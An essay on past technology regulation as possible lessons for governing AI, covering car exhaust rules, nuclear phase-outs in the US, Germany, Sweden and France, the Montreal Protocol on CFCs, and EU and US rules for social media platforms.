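Courts may still restore some of what the EPA repealed. Massachusetts, California and others challenged the repeal in March, and the case was still pending on November 19 (Jones 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*). California's power to set its own vehicle standards is also in dispute. In September a judge temporarily stopped the EPA from requiring congressional approval for the exemption that gives the state this power (Beamer 2026, *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California’s Vehicle Pollution Standards*).

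The older limits had firmer legal support. Congress wrote the 90% cut into law, whereas the greenhouse gas limits rested on an agency's finding that a later administration could withdraw. The older limits are also easier for today's carmakers to meet, because they have been designing cars with converters for a long time. Converters do not reduce carbon dioxide, so to cut it, carmakers have to sell electric cars or cars that burn less fuel. Companies and drivers therefore had more to gain from repealing the greenhouse gas limits.

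### Why steering worked

Regulators could measure the pollution they wanted to reduce. A laboratory could run a car through a standard test and weigh each pollutant in its exhaust, so a company could not satisfy the law by promising to be careful. But companies could still cheat. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars had software that detected official tests and reduced emissions mainly during them. It is less clear whether regulators can find comparable targets for AI models.

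Companies also had a workable substitute for the old designs. A converter fits into the exhaust system of an ordinary engine, so carmakers did not have to replace their factories and drivers did not have to change their habits. This fits Hirsh's view that regulation can redirect a large system when engineers have an alternative to offer. Substitutes would later matter in the international agreement on CFCs too. Two Japanese companies, Honda and Toyo Kogyo (now Mazda), made the American companies' complaints less believable because both planned to sell cars with new engines that had very low emissions without a converter.

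Finally, the rules applied to every car sold in the United States, wherever it was built. GM could not have avoided them by moving a factory to another country, and foreign rivals gained no advantage in the American market from looser rules at home. To escape the rules, a company would have had to stop selling cars to 100 million American drivers. Limits on data centers are easier to escape, because a company can build in another state or country and still serve the same customers.

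## Nuclear power: a backlash that stopped construction

Carmakers met the exhaust rules and went on selling cars, but many opponents of nuclear power wanted to end its use altogether, and in Germany they succeeded. By the end of the 1970s, the United States, West Germany, Sweden and France all had broadly similar reactors. The four countries' politics then diverged, so comparing them helps to separate the effect of voters' choices from the effect of the technology's costs.

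### American orders before and after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water, and part of its core melted. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, maintains in *Nuclear Power in the USA* that the accident injured nobody and exposed nobody to harmful radiation.

Reactor building in the United States began to decline five years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which people often blame for ending it. In the second half of 1974, utilities postponed about half of their nuclear projects and canceled nine reactors. According to a government report quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, the causes were worsening finances and lower forecasts of electricity demand. Companies started no new reactors between 1977 and 2013, a gap that began two years before the accident.

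The accident mattered more to reactors that utilities had already begun. In 1979 utilities held construction permits for about 95 reactors and eventually put only 53 into service, according to DNA India. POWER's *THE BIG PICTURE* counts 100 reactors delayed or canceled by 1983, nearly 45% of the capacity ordered, after utilities had spent about $10 billion on the scrapped projects. According to a tally by the antinuclear group Beyond Nuclear, cited in The Christian Science Monitor's *The bumpy road to nuclear energy*, utilities ordered 253 reactors in all, canceled 71 before construction and abandoned 50 during it.

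Delay is especially expensive for a nuclear plant. If a utility has borrowed $2 billion at 10% interest for a half-built reactor, each year of delay adds $200 million to the cost before the plant has sold any electricity. So regulators who ordered design changes after the accident, and opponents who fought over licenses, could badly damage a project without banning anything. Collingridge blamed long lead times and heavy capital needs for making technologies inflexible, but they also make a reactor easy to stop before it opens.

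The American backlash helped stop construction of new reactors, but it left most of the existing industry in place. Once a reactor was running, its owner had good reason to keep it running, because fuel is a small part of the cost of nuclear power. Three decades after the accident, 104 American reactors still supplied about 20% of the country's electricity.

### Why reactors became so expensive

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined five decades of American data and found that more than half of the cost increase from 1976 to 1987 came from "soft" factors outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. Building the same design again usually cost more than building it the first time, although repetition makes most products cheaper. The cost of the containment building, which encloses the reactor,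 more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Safety rules explained only part of that increase, although the nuclear industry's supporters tend to blame regulation for the rising costs.

McMahon's *3 reasons nuclear power plants are more expensive in the West* reports that a separate study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that a reactor costs $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt of capacity in South Korea and China and more than $8,000 in the West. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, that is a difference of at least $4 billion. The researchers thought project design and construction management mattered much more than regulation.

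Regulation may still explain part of the rise in costs. If a safety rule changes halfway through construction, engineers have to redraw the plans while workers wait, and the extra cost appears in the accounts as labor and supervision. But weak demand would have hurt the industry even if costs had stayed level. Utilities had ordered reactors expecting electricity use to keep growing fast. Growth slowed after the oil price shocks of the 1970s, so the forecasts that Collingridge thought could keep a technology expanding were no longer accurate.

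The history of American nuclear power is only moderate evidence for the power of a public backlash. Public opposition probably ended projects that were already in trouble because of high costs and weak demand. It is less likely to explain why utilities ordered so few reactors over the next thirty years, since for much of that time they could generate electricity more cheaply from gas.

### Germany leaves, returns and leaves again

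Germany is a clearer test, because politicians there closed reactors that were still profitable. Protests against nuclear sites began in the 1970s and grew after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which spread radioactive fallout over much of the country. The Social Democrats and the Greens formed a government in 1998, and in 2000 they reached an agreement with the utilities to phase out nuclear power.

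A 2002 law put the agreement into effect. It banned new reactors and gave each existing one a quota of electricity it could still produce. An owner could transfer an old reactor's quota to a newer one, and a reactor had to close once it had no quota left. The law set no final date, but the government expected the last closure in about 2022.

A conservative government under Angela Merkel then reversed course in December 2010, giving seven reactors eight more years and the other ten 14 more (Appunn, 2023, *Q&A*). On March 11, 2011, a tsunami struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. About 250,000 Germans protested in the following days and weeks (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*). Within days of the accident, Merkel's government suspended the extension and took eight older reactors offline. Before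 the end of March, her party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for almost six decades, to a coalition led by the Greens. That summer parliament made the eight closures permanent and set closing dates for the other nine reactors, the last at the end of 2022.

Public opinion later changed again. In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the exit. In 2022 Russia cut its gas deliveries, energy prices soared, and polls showed that a majority wanted to keep the last three reactors running longer. The government extended their operation by about three and a half months. By the time they closed on April 15, 2023, roughly two-thirds of Germans opposed the shutdown.

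The reactors' owners did not want another extension either. They had reassigned staff, ended contracts with suppliers and run short of fuel, and their licenses were about to expire. Like railway rate control, the exit had become entrenched, because politicians who regretted it would have had to rebuild an industry to reverse it. The debate has continued. Brussels Signal's *Former German finance minister claims nuclear phase-out has not harmed the country* (2026) quotes the head of the International Energy Agency calling the exit a "historic mistake".

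### What the owners received

Four companies owned the reactors. They and outside analysts put the losses from the 2011 decision at about €19 billion, according to WISE International, an antinuclear group. The companies asked the courts only to make the government compensate them, not to reopen the plants.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016) explains why they got much less. The judges held that the exit was largely lawful. It was not an expropriation, because the state had not acquired the reactors for itself or anyone else. Parliament could also cancel the 2010 extension without paying for the lost years, since the companies had done nothing to earn them and had only a few months to rely on them.

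The government did have to make up for two kinds of loss. The new closing dates kept two companies from using all of their 2002 quotas, which had been part of the original bargain. Companies had also invested in their reactors between December 2010 and March 2011, when the government was encouraging them to expect the reactors to run longer.

A 2018 German law offered energy companies up to €1 billion in compensation, but the court found it inadequate. In March 2021 the government and the companies settled for about €2.4 billion, as Clean Energy Wire's *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros* reported.

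| Company | Loss claimed or estimated | Payment agreed in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| E.ON | €8 billion | €42.5 million |
| RWE | €6 billion (analysts' estimate) | €880 million |
| Vattenfall | €4.7 billion | €1,425 million |
| EnBW | not given | €80 million |

Vattenfall, owned by the Swedish state, also dropped a claim before an international tribunal in Washington. Cyprus Mail's *Germany to pay €2.6bn to close nuclear plants* (2021) gives a higher total because it includes €181 million for production rights that Vattenfall had sold to E.ON.

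Jarvis and his co-authors estimate that the closures reduced nuclear plant owners' operating profits, and the settlement was worth less than two years of those losses. The same companies also owned coal plants, which earned more after the reactors closed. The government could afford to close lawful assets mainly because the companies had already accepted the 2002 law, which ended their right to run the reactors indefinitely. A government that closed an industry without such an agreement might have to pay far more.

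### What the exit cost everyone else

To measure the exit's wider costs, Jarvis and colleagues had to estimate what would have happened without it. They trained a statistical model on about 4.5 million hourly power plant records from 2015 to 2017 to predict each plant's output from demand, weather, fuel prices and the other plants available. They used it to predict every plant's output from 2010 to 2017 twice, once with the closures and once as if the ten reactors that closed in those years had kept running at 80% of their capacity.

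The closures removed about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal plants replaced 28.5 of these, imports 10.2 and gas plants 8.3, and most of the rest came from lignite, a dirtier kind of coal. The closures raised carbon dioxide emissions from power plants by 13%, and the extra air pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year.

| Effect of the closures | Cost per year, in 2017 dollars |
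|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | $8.7 billion |
| Illness from air pollution | $0.2 billion |
| Climate damage | $1.8 billion |
| More expensive electricity production and imports | $1.6 billion |
| Lower accident risk and less nuclear waste | $0.2 billion saved |
| Total | $12.2 billion |

The largest figure comes from multiplying about 1,100 deaths by $7.9 million, an estimate of what Germans would pay to prevent one death. With a value of $3 million per death, the total falls to $6.4 billion. The table relies on plants' reported emissions. When the economists instead used readings from pollution monitors near the plants, the cost of the deaths fell to $4.3 billion. In the version published in 2022, Jarvis and colleagues extended the analysis to 2019 and put the whole cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

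They also asked how likely an accident would have to be to justify the closures. At $12 billion a year, the exit would cost about $250 billion over 21 years. The highest estimates of the Fukushima accident's cost are around $750 billion, so the closures would be justified only if Germany otherwise had about a one-in-three chance of a similar accident in that time. One forecast they cite gives a 50% chance of such an accident somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so if they were as dangerous as the average, its risk over the same 21 years would be about 1% or less.

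Defenders of the exit point out that Germany's emissions fell while its reactors closed. Ramana and Delumeau (2020) show that coal-fired generation rose about 10% between 2011 and 2013 but had fallen well below its 2011 level by 2018. They add that companies had planned the new coal plants before Fukushima. The energy economist Kemfert (2024) told a parliamentary inquiry that electricity prices fell after the last closures and that emissions from power generation fell 24% in 2023.

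These figures are compatible with the study, because emissions can fall and still be higher than they would have been with the reactors running. Renuart and Li tested this differently in *Environmental impact of 2011 Germany's nuclear shutdown*, comparing Germany with a weighted average of other European countries. Between 2010 and 2015, nitrogen oxide emissions fell by about 7% in Germany and 14% in the comparison group.

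A better objection is that Germany might have built less wind and solar power if it had kept its reactors. Jarvis and his co-authors allowed for this by assuming that, without the exit, Germany would have generated 30 terawatt-hours less renewable electricity by 2017, which reduced their estimate of the yearly cost to $10.4 billion. But their test covers only the response to the 2011 decision. The government that negotiated the first exit also created the subsidies that started the renewables boom, and nobody can say with confidence whether a pro-nuclear government would have done the same.

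The climate harm is also open to dispute. European power plants need permits to emit carbon dioxide, and the number of permits is capped. Germany's environment agency, UBA (2011), argued that burning more coal and gas in Germany would therefore not raise total emissions in the European Union. But there was a large surplus of permits for much of the decade, so cuts elsewhere probably did not fully offset the extra German emissions. Even a perfect cap on carbon dioxide would not have protected people living near German coal plants from soot.

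Other estimates of the deaths vary widely. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, 2025) attributes 5,800 deaths to the exit in total, while *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2025), by WePlanet, a campaign group that favors nuclear power, attributes 19,200. Such totals depend heavily on which coal plants would otherwise have closed. The evidence that the exit increased air pollution is much stronger than the evidence for any particular death toll.

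### Sweden voted to stop, and France kept building

Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in March 1980, a year after Three Mile Island. All three options on the ballot would have ended it eventually. The strictest, which would have closed the existing reactors within ten years, received 38.7% of the vote. The other two allowed Sweden to finish the reactors it was building and close them all once the economy could bear it. Parliament then set 2010 as the deadline for closing the last reactor.

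The number of Swedish reactors meanwhile doubled, from six to twelve. Sweden had little coal and had decided to protect its remaining wild rivers from dams, so it had no easy replacement for nuclear power. The government closed two reactors at Barsebäck, in 1999 and 2005, but it had already abandoned the 2010 deadline. In 2010 parliament voted to let companies replace old reactors with new ones. Four more reactors later closed, largely because they no longer made money, and six were still running more than forty years after the referendum. Voters had approved a distant goal, and the fear that followed Three Mile Island had faded by the time later politicians had to carry it out.

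France never held a referendum on nuclear power. After the oil shock of 1973, the government ordered dozens of reactors for the state-owned utility, EDF, and by the end of the century they supplied about three-quarters of the country's electricity. Opponents protested in large numbers but had few ways to delay projects that the state planned, financed and owned. They won some local victories, most notably in 1981, when President François Mitterrand canceled a plant at Plogoff in Brittany. In 2022 President Emmanuel Macron announced plans for six more reactors.

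France supported nuclear power but still had the kind of trouble that American utilities had. The estimated cost of a new reactor at Flamanville rose from €3.4 billion to more than €19 billion, and construction ran more than a decade late. This is further evidence that opposition was only one cause of the American cancellations. France's large fleet did not guarantee a steady supply either. In the summer of 2022, maintenance, corrosion and low rivers shut down more than half of the country's reactors at one point, and Germany exported electricity to France.

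### Why Germany kept coal longer

Germany closed 17 reactors that had supplied about a quarter of its electricity, which shows that voters can stop an established technology. But coal was more firmly established, and more harmful in ordinary use. Mining had employed people in several German states for 200 years, and its workers had considerable political influence. Nuclear power was newer and had fewer defenders. Germany agreed to end coal power only in 2020, with a deadline of 2038. The theory of entrenchment therefore explains the order of the closures better than whether a closure was possible.

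The exit ended the risk of an accident at a working German reactor, but Germany still has radioactive waste and no permanent place to store it, and its environment ministry has warned that aging reactors in neighboring countries remain a severe danger. In *Out of phase*, Deschenes (2022) thinks people noticed the danger from reactors more than the danger from coal because a nuclear accident is visible, while a particular death is hard to trace to a particular coal plant.

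A voter may reasonably accept being worse off on average to avoid a small chance of catastrophe, and the constitutional court allowed parliament to consider such fears even though Fukushima had revealed no new danger. But people who opposed reactors mainly to protect their health probably increased the risk to it for as long as coal plants replaced the lost power, and opponents of AI could make the same kind of mistake.

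## CFCs: replacing a product used worldwide

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic chemicals that manufacturers once used worldwide in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foams. They damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments have ended almost all production of CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, a treaty signed in 1987. Most substitutes did the same job with less harm, whereas Germany replaced much of its nuclear power with coal.

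### A cheap chemical with many uses

A refrigerator carries heat out of its cabinet with a fluid that evaporates inside and condenses outside. Early models used poisonous fluids such as ammonia. In the 1920s, General Motors' laboratories discovered that CFCs, which were cheap and not toxic, could replace them. Companies later used CFCs to propel aerosol sprays, make the bubbles in foam insulation and clean electronic parts (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). By the mid-1970s the American company DuPont, which sold CFCs as Freon, had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

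A DuPont spokesman estimated in 1975 that industries directly relevant to CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people. DuPont had a reason to exaggerate, but even $8 billion was only about 0.5% of GDP. Officials therefore had less to fear from regulating CFCs than from regulating railways or carmakers, although people owned billions of dollars' worth of equipment that needed CFCs to run.

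CFCs barely break down near the ground. Air currents carry them up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes one of an ozone molecule's three oxygen atoms and leaves ordinary oxygen. Further reactions free the chlorine to do the same again, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. According to the American agency NOAA (2026), the process is most destructive over Antarctica, where winds trap very cold air and the clouds that form there help the chlorine react.

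### The aerosol backlash

CFCs had been on sale for more than forty years before anyone described the danger they posed to the ozone layer. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a theory in *Nature* in 1974 that sunlight would break CFCs down in the upper atmosphere, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone.

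DuPont and other companies paid for research into the theory and asked officials to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. In a later position statement, DuPont said the theory predicted only gradual ozone loss, so there seemed to be time to study it first. But CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so if the theory was right, each year of waiting would add to damage that nobody could quickly undo.

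Consumers began buying fewer aerosols before governments banned CFCs in them. As sales fell, the household products company Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other large companies followed. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and in 1978 federal agencies banned nearly all of them nationwide. American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market and had more factories than they needed, which kept their prices low for over a decade. European governments rejected the ban, and their companies kept selling CFCs for aerosols.

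Public attention faded once the sprays were gone. In 1980 the EPA proposed regulating other uses of CFCs, and producers and their customers formed an association to oppose the rules. The National Academy of Sciences then lowered its forecast of ozone loss from about 16% to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new regulation. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. Its scientists had identified several by the late 1970s, but these were too toxic or too expensive to compete while CFCs remained legal.

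### DuPont changes its position

In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Nobody had predicted such a large or rapid loss, and researchers disagreed about whether chlorine was the cause. The "hole" frightened the public more than forecasts of gradual decline had.

In 1986, two DuPont scientists reviewed the evidence and concluded that continued growth in CFC use would significantly reduce the ozone layer. Growing use in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had by then more than offset the fall in aerosols. One of the scientists also thought that Congress or the EPA would impose strict domestic rules unless the industry acted. That September, DuPont endorsed international limits on CFC production.

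The company also had a commercial reason. CFCs had become a low-profit commodity, while DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, with only a few companies able to make them. An international limit would create a market for the substitutes and stop European rivals from selling cheap CFCs. The CFC patents expired in the 1940s, according to Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, which contradicts the suggestion some people have made that DuPont changed its mind because its patents were running out.

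DuPont still resisted deep cuts after governments signed the treaty in September 1987. *Du Pont*, a paper by the campaign group Greenpeace, quotes a March 4, 1988 letter in which the company's chairman, Richard Heckert, told senators that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Less than three weeks later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that Heckert gave no date and that the company was responding to a scientific report from the week before. That report found that CFCs had probably thinned the ozone layer by 2.3% between 1969 and 1986.

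A DuPont executive later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had already made the important choice in 1986, when it began moving toward substitutes. The new findings made faster regulation likely, and DuPont wanted the credit for moving first.

### How the treaty works

The original treaty required rich countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at its 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from 1993 and 50% from 1998. Poorer countries that used little could wait ten more years.

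Members meet every year and can tighten the treaty as they learn more. A two-thirds majority can bring forward a deadline for every member without new ratification, though adding a chemical requires a formal amendment. In London in 1990, members agreed to end CFC production by 2000. Two years later, they moved the deadline for rich countries to 1996. The amended *1987 Montreal Protocol* (1987) also covers solvents, the pesticide methyl bromide and several groups of CFC substitutes that also proved harmful.

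The London meeting also created a fund to help poorer countries switch away from CFCs. Those countries argued that rich countries, which consumed more than 80% of all CFCs, had caused the problem. China and India, whose use was growing, joined the treaty only after members had agreed on the fund.

The treaty limited trade with non-members from the beginning. Under the original wording, given in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, members had to ban imports of CFCs from countries outside the treaty within a year of its taking effect. They were later to ban imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Non-members could avoid these bans by proving that they met the same limits as members, so the bans penalized countries for using CFCs freely rather than for not signing.

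Selling to outsiders became unattractive too. The treaty measures a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports. If a country made 100 tons and exported 40, its consumption was 60 tons. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to outsiders, according to the text in Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), East Germany's law gazette. If the 40 tons went to an outsider, the exporter's consumption counted as 100 tons.

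### Why staying out stopped paying

Without trade limits, a country could stay out of the treaty and benefit from other countries' restraint while still using cheap CFCs. Its factories could also gain customers as members cut production. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) present the economist Scott Barrett's model of how a trade ban changes these incentives.

Suppose there are 101 identical countries. Giving up CFCs costs each country $100 million a year, even after counting the benefit to its own people. Each country gains $2 million a year from each partner with which it trades CFCs and products containing them. If members can trade freely with outsiders, a country saves $100 million a year by staying out, however many others join. If members trade only with each other, whether a country saves money by staying out depends on how many others have joined.

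| Other countries in the treaty | Yearly cost of joining | Yearly cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $100 million + $160 million in lost trade = $260 million | $40 million in lost trade |
| 50 | $100 million + $100 million = $200 million | $100 million |
| 75 | $100 million + $50 million = $150 million | $150 million |
| 90 | $100 million + $20 million = $120 million | $180 million |

A country that cares only about its own costs will join once more than 75 others have, and will stay out if fewer than 75 have. With fewer than 50 members, the trade ban discourages joining, because a country would lose more trade by joining than by staying out. The treaty reduced this problem by taking effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it. The United States and the main European producers joined at the start, so an outsider immediately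 faced the loss of the largest markets. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how the market open to outsiders shrank until countries were almost forced to join.

A trade ban puts less pressure on countries with large home markets. A small country that exported refrigerators had much to lose, but China and India could sell to their own large populations. The threat of lost trade might not have persuaded them to join without the fund, which lowered their costs of joining.

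Members also considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. They decided this was impractical because customs officers can't tell how a finished circuit board was cleaned. An agreement on AI would face the same difficulty with goods designed using AI.

### Production and the ozone layer

Every country has ratified the original treaty. At the members' meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, in November 2026, the Ozone Secretariat said members had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Since about 2000, the amount of these substances in the air above Antarctica has fallen a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

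The ozone layer takes much longer to recover than factories take to close. According to a 2022 scientific assessment, it should return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Late regulation worked, but people will live with the effects of the delay until the ozone layer recovers, which over Antarctica would be almost eighty years after the treaty.

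The hole's size in any one year is a poor measure of this recovery. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole among the smallest in decades, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. NOAA attributes the 2026 hole's size to unusually strong winds around Antarctica and quotes an estimate that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine levels had been as high as in 2000. Wildfire smoke and volcanic eruptions also affect the hole, as *Potential drivers of the recent large Antarctic ozone holes* points out, which makes the recovery harder to measure.

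Replacing CFCs created a smaller problem, because many companies switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the treaty's members agreed to reduce HFCs as well. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production of HFCs peaked in 2023. By November 2026, 176 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified the agreement, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

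A shortage of money may limit further progress. The treaty's experts had estimated that poorer countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion from the fund for 2027 to 2029, allAfrica reported during the Kigali meeting. Members agreed on $695 million, of which $360 million was new.

### The illegal CFC-11

In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, used mainly in foam, had been rising since about 2012, even though countries had reported almost no production since 2010. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. A campaign group found Chinese foam manufacturers using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government inspected factories and destroyed illegal stocks, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to roughly their level before the rise.

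The unexpected CFC-11 emissions probably did little damage. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* found very little effect at the time of the study. But foam holds most of its CFC-11 for years, so the detected emissions could have come from much larger production. If companies had put this CFC-11 in foam and phased out production over ten years, the ozone hole would take about two years longer to recover.

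Scientists caught this violation because they could measure CFC-11 in the air without relying on government reports. The treaty's trade limits did not help because China was a member and the factories supplied the domestic market. Detecting the increase took about six years, and many regions still have no monitoring station close enough to locate a source. At the Kigali meeting, members discussed new stations and stronger measures against illegal trade but could not agree on either.

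Legal emissions may now do more harm than this violation did. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories convert into other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, put the usual figure at 3.6% and found that production was rising. They expect these emissions to delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years unless new controls are introduced. Dichloromethane, a solvent the treaty does not cover, could delay recovery over Antarctica by about five years if emissions stay near their 2019 level, according to *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations*.

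### Why the agreement succeeded

Researchers were still arguing about what had caused the ozone hole in 1987, so clear science can't explain why governments signed the treaty that year. Aircraft measurements that tied the ozone loss to chlorine came out just after the signing. Better evidence does help explain why members strengthened the treaty so quickly.

The small number of producers made negotiation and monitoring easier, but a few large companies can also organize against a rule, as CFC producers did in 1980. By 1986 their interests had changed. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont's prospect of profits from substitutes was essential, along with public fear of the ozone hole and the threat of domestic rules. Those profits depended on regulation, since customers would not pay five times as much for substitutes while CFCs were legal. The consumer backlash of the 1970s had also helped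 make CFCs less profitable, which gave producers less reason to defend them.

DuPont did not get everything it wanted. Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and limited some of the substitutes DuPont was planning to sell. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or processes that needed no cleaning, instead of waiting for DuPont's replacement. A company that expects to profit from regulation can make a new rule possible without controlling what the government does next.

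Governments signed the treaty before substitutes were ready, so it worked partly by forcing companies to develop them. The Los Angeles Times article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported in 1988 that the leading replacement for refrigerators still needed at least five years of safety tests. It also reported DuPont's warning that owners might have to redesign airtight buildings to let in breezes if alternatives came too late. But the companies already knew which chemicals to test, and people who depended on refrigerators had no attachment to the chemical inside them. Switching also cost users little. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 of CFCs, a substitute ten times as expensive would raise its price by less than 4%.

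This low cost probably did more than the treaty's design to persuade the first countries to act. The trade limits and the fund better explain why nearly all the others followed. Governments have found it harder to copy the approach for climate change, where cutting emissions affects almost every industry. Barrett criticizes the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, for covering all sectors and greenhouse gases in a single agreement, because enforcement then depends on its weakest part.

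## Social media: rules that came after billions of users

In 1996, the United States Congress largely freed websites from liability for what their users posted. Social media companies grew under that law, and governments placed few serious limits on them until they had billions of users. At a Senate hearing on AI in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal said Congress had missed its chance to regulate social media and should not repeat the mistake. Since then, governments and courts have tried to change the platforms.

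### The decision to protect platforms

Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996 in response to two court rulings. In 1991 a judge ruled that the online service CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter, because it did not review what it carried. In 1995 another judge ruled that a rival, Prodigy, could be liable for a user's post, because it did remove offensive material. A company therefore took a greater legal risk if it tried to moderate its service.

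Under Section 230, courts may not treat a website as the publisher of something a user wrote, and a site can delete posts in good faith without becoming liable for the rest. The law does not protect sites from federal criminal charges or copyright claims. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that the protection applied even when someone had told the company that a post was false.

Congress's attempts to protect children show that early rules can fail too. The same 1996 act made it a crime to send them indecent material online, but the Supreme Court struck that part down a year later. A 1998 law restricted the collection of data from children under 13. Platforms responded by asking users to confirm they were at least 13, and many children gave a false birth date.

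Facebook opened in 2004, reached a billion monthly users in 2012 and passed three billion in 2023. Section 230 can't explain all of this growth, because Facebook also spread quickly in Europe, where platforms lost their protection once they knew about illegal content. Congress also couldn't have written rules for endless feeds or "like" buttons in 1996, because they didn't exist yet.

The later rules differ in how much they changed what users see and do.

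| Intervention | Changes to the product | Paperwork, money or ownership |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (2018) | Consent requests; fewer outside trackers for a time | Records of data use; fines |
| EU Digital Services Act (2023 for the largest platforms) | A feed not based on profiling; no targeted ads for minors | Yearly risk assessments; outside audits; fines |
| American TikTok law (2024) | A retrained recommendation algorithm | New owners |
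| Australian age limit (2025) | No accounts for under-16s | Fines for weak enforcement |
| Meta's settlement with American states (2026) | Time limits, a night block and hidden "like" counts for teenagers | Up to $17.1 billion; confidential audits |

### What EU data protection law changed

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, when Facebook already had more than two billion users. It requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide yearly revenue.

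The GDPR reduced tracking, but the effect was partly temporary. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) examined the outside companies that supplied more than 27,000 websites with services such as advertising and audience measurement. A week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. By the end of 2018 the total had recovered, but websites still used fewer advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

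Websites tended to keep the largest suppliers, so concentration in this market rose by 17% at first. But concentration can rise without the largest suppliers gaining any business. If a site uses Google and two small companies and drops one of the small ones, Google's share of that site's suppliers rises from a third to a half. The rise had also faded by the end of the year, so this study does not show that the law permanently strengthened Google and Facebook.

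People who refuse tracking can make everyone else easier to track. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023) found that a company serving online travel sites could no longer track about 12.5% of consumers after they opted out, but could follow the rest for longer. Many of those who opted out had probably been deleting their cookies, the small files that identify a browser, so each had looked like a series of new visitors. Without them, the company's data was more accurate and each remaining consumer was worth more to advertisers.

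Several studies found that the law discouraged new businesses. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) compared venture capital investment in European and American technology companies, and estimated that the law reduced the number of European deals by 17.6% and their average size by 39.6%. Their data covered only the first few months, and some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store. About a third of the available apps left after the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. The study estimates what users lost by having fewer apps, but does not put a value on their privacy.

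The GDPR was slow to change the largest platforms. On the day it took effect, campaigners complained that Facebook was making people accept personalized advertising to use the service. Irish regulators ruled against the company more than four years later, and in late 2023 Meta, Facebook's owner, let Europeans either consent or pay for a version without ads. In November 2024, under pressure from a newer EU competition law, Meta began letting non-paying users choose less personalized ads. In April 2025 the European Commission fined it €200 million for the period before it offered that option.

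### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) deals more directly with how platforms work. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their services' risks each year, reduce those risks and pay for outside audits. They must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide yearly revenue, or about $12 billion for Meta.

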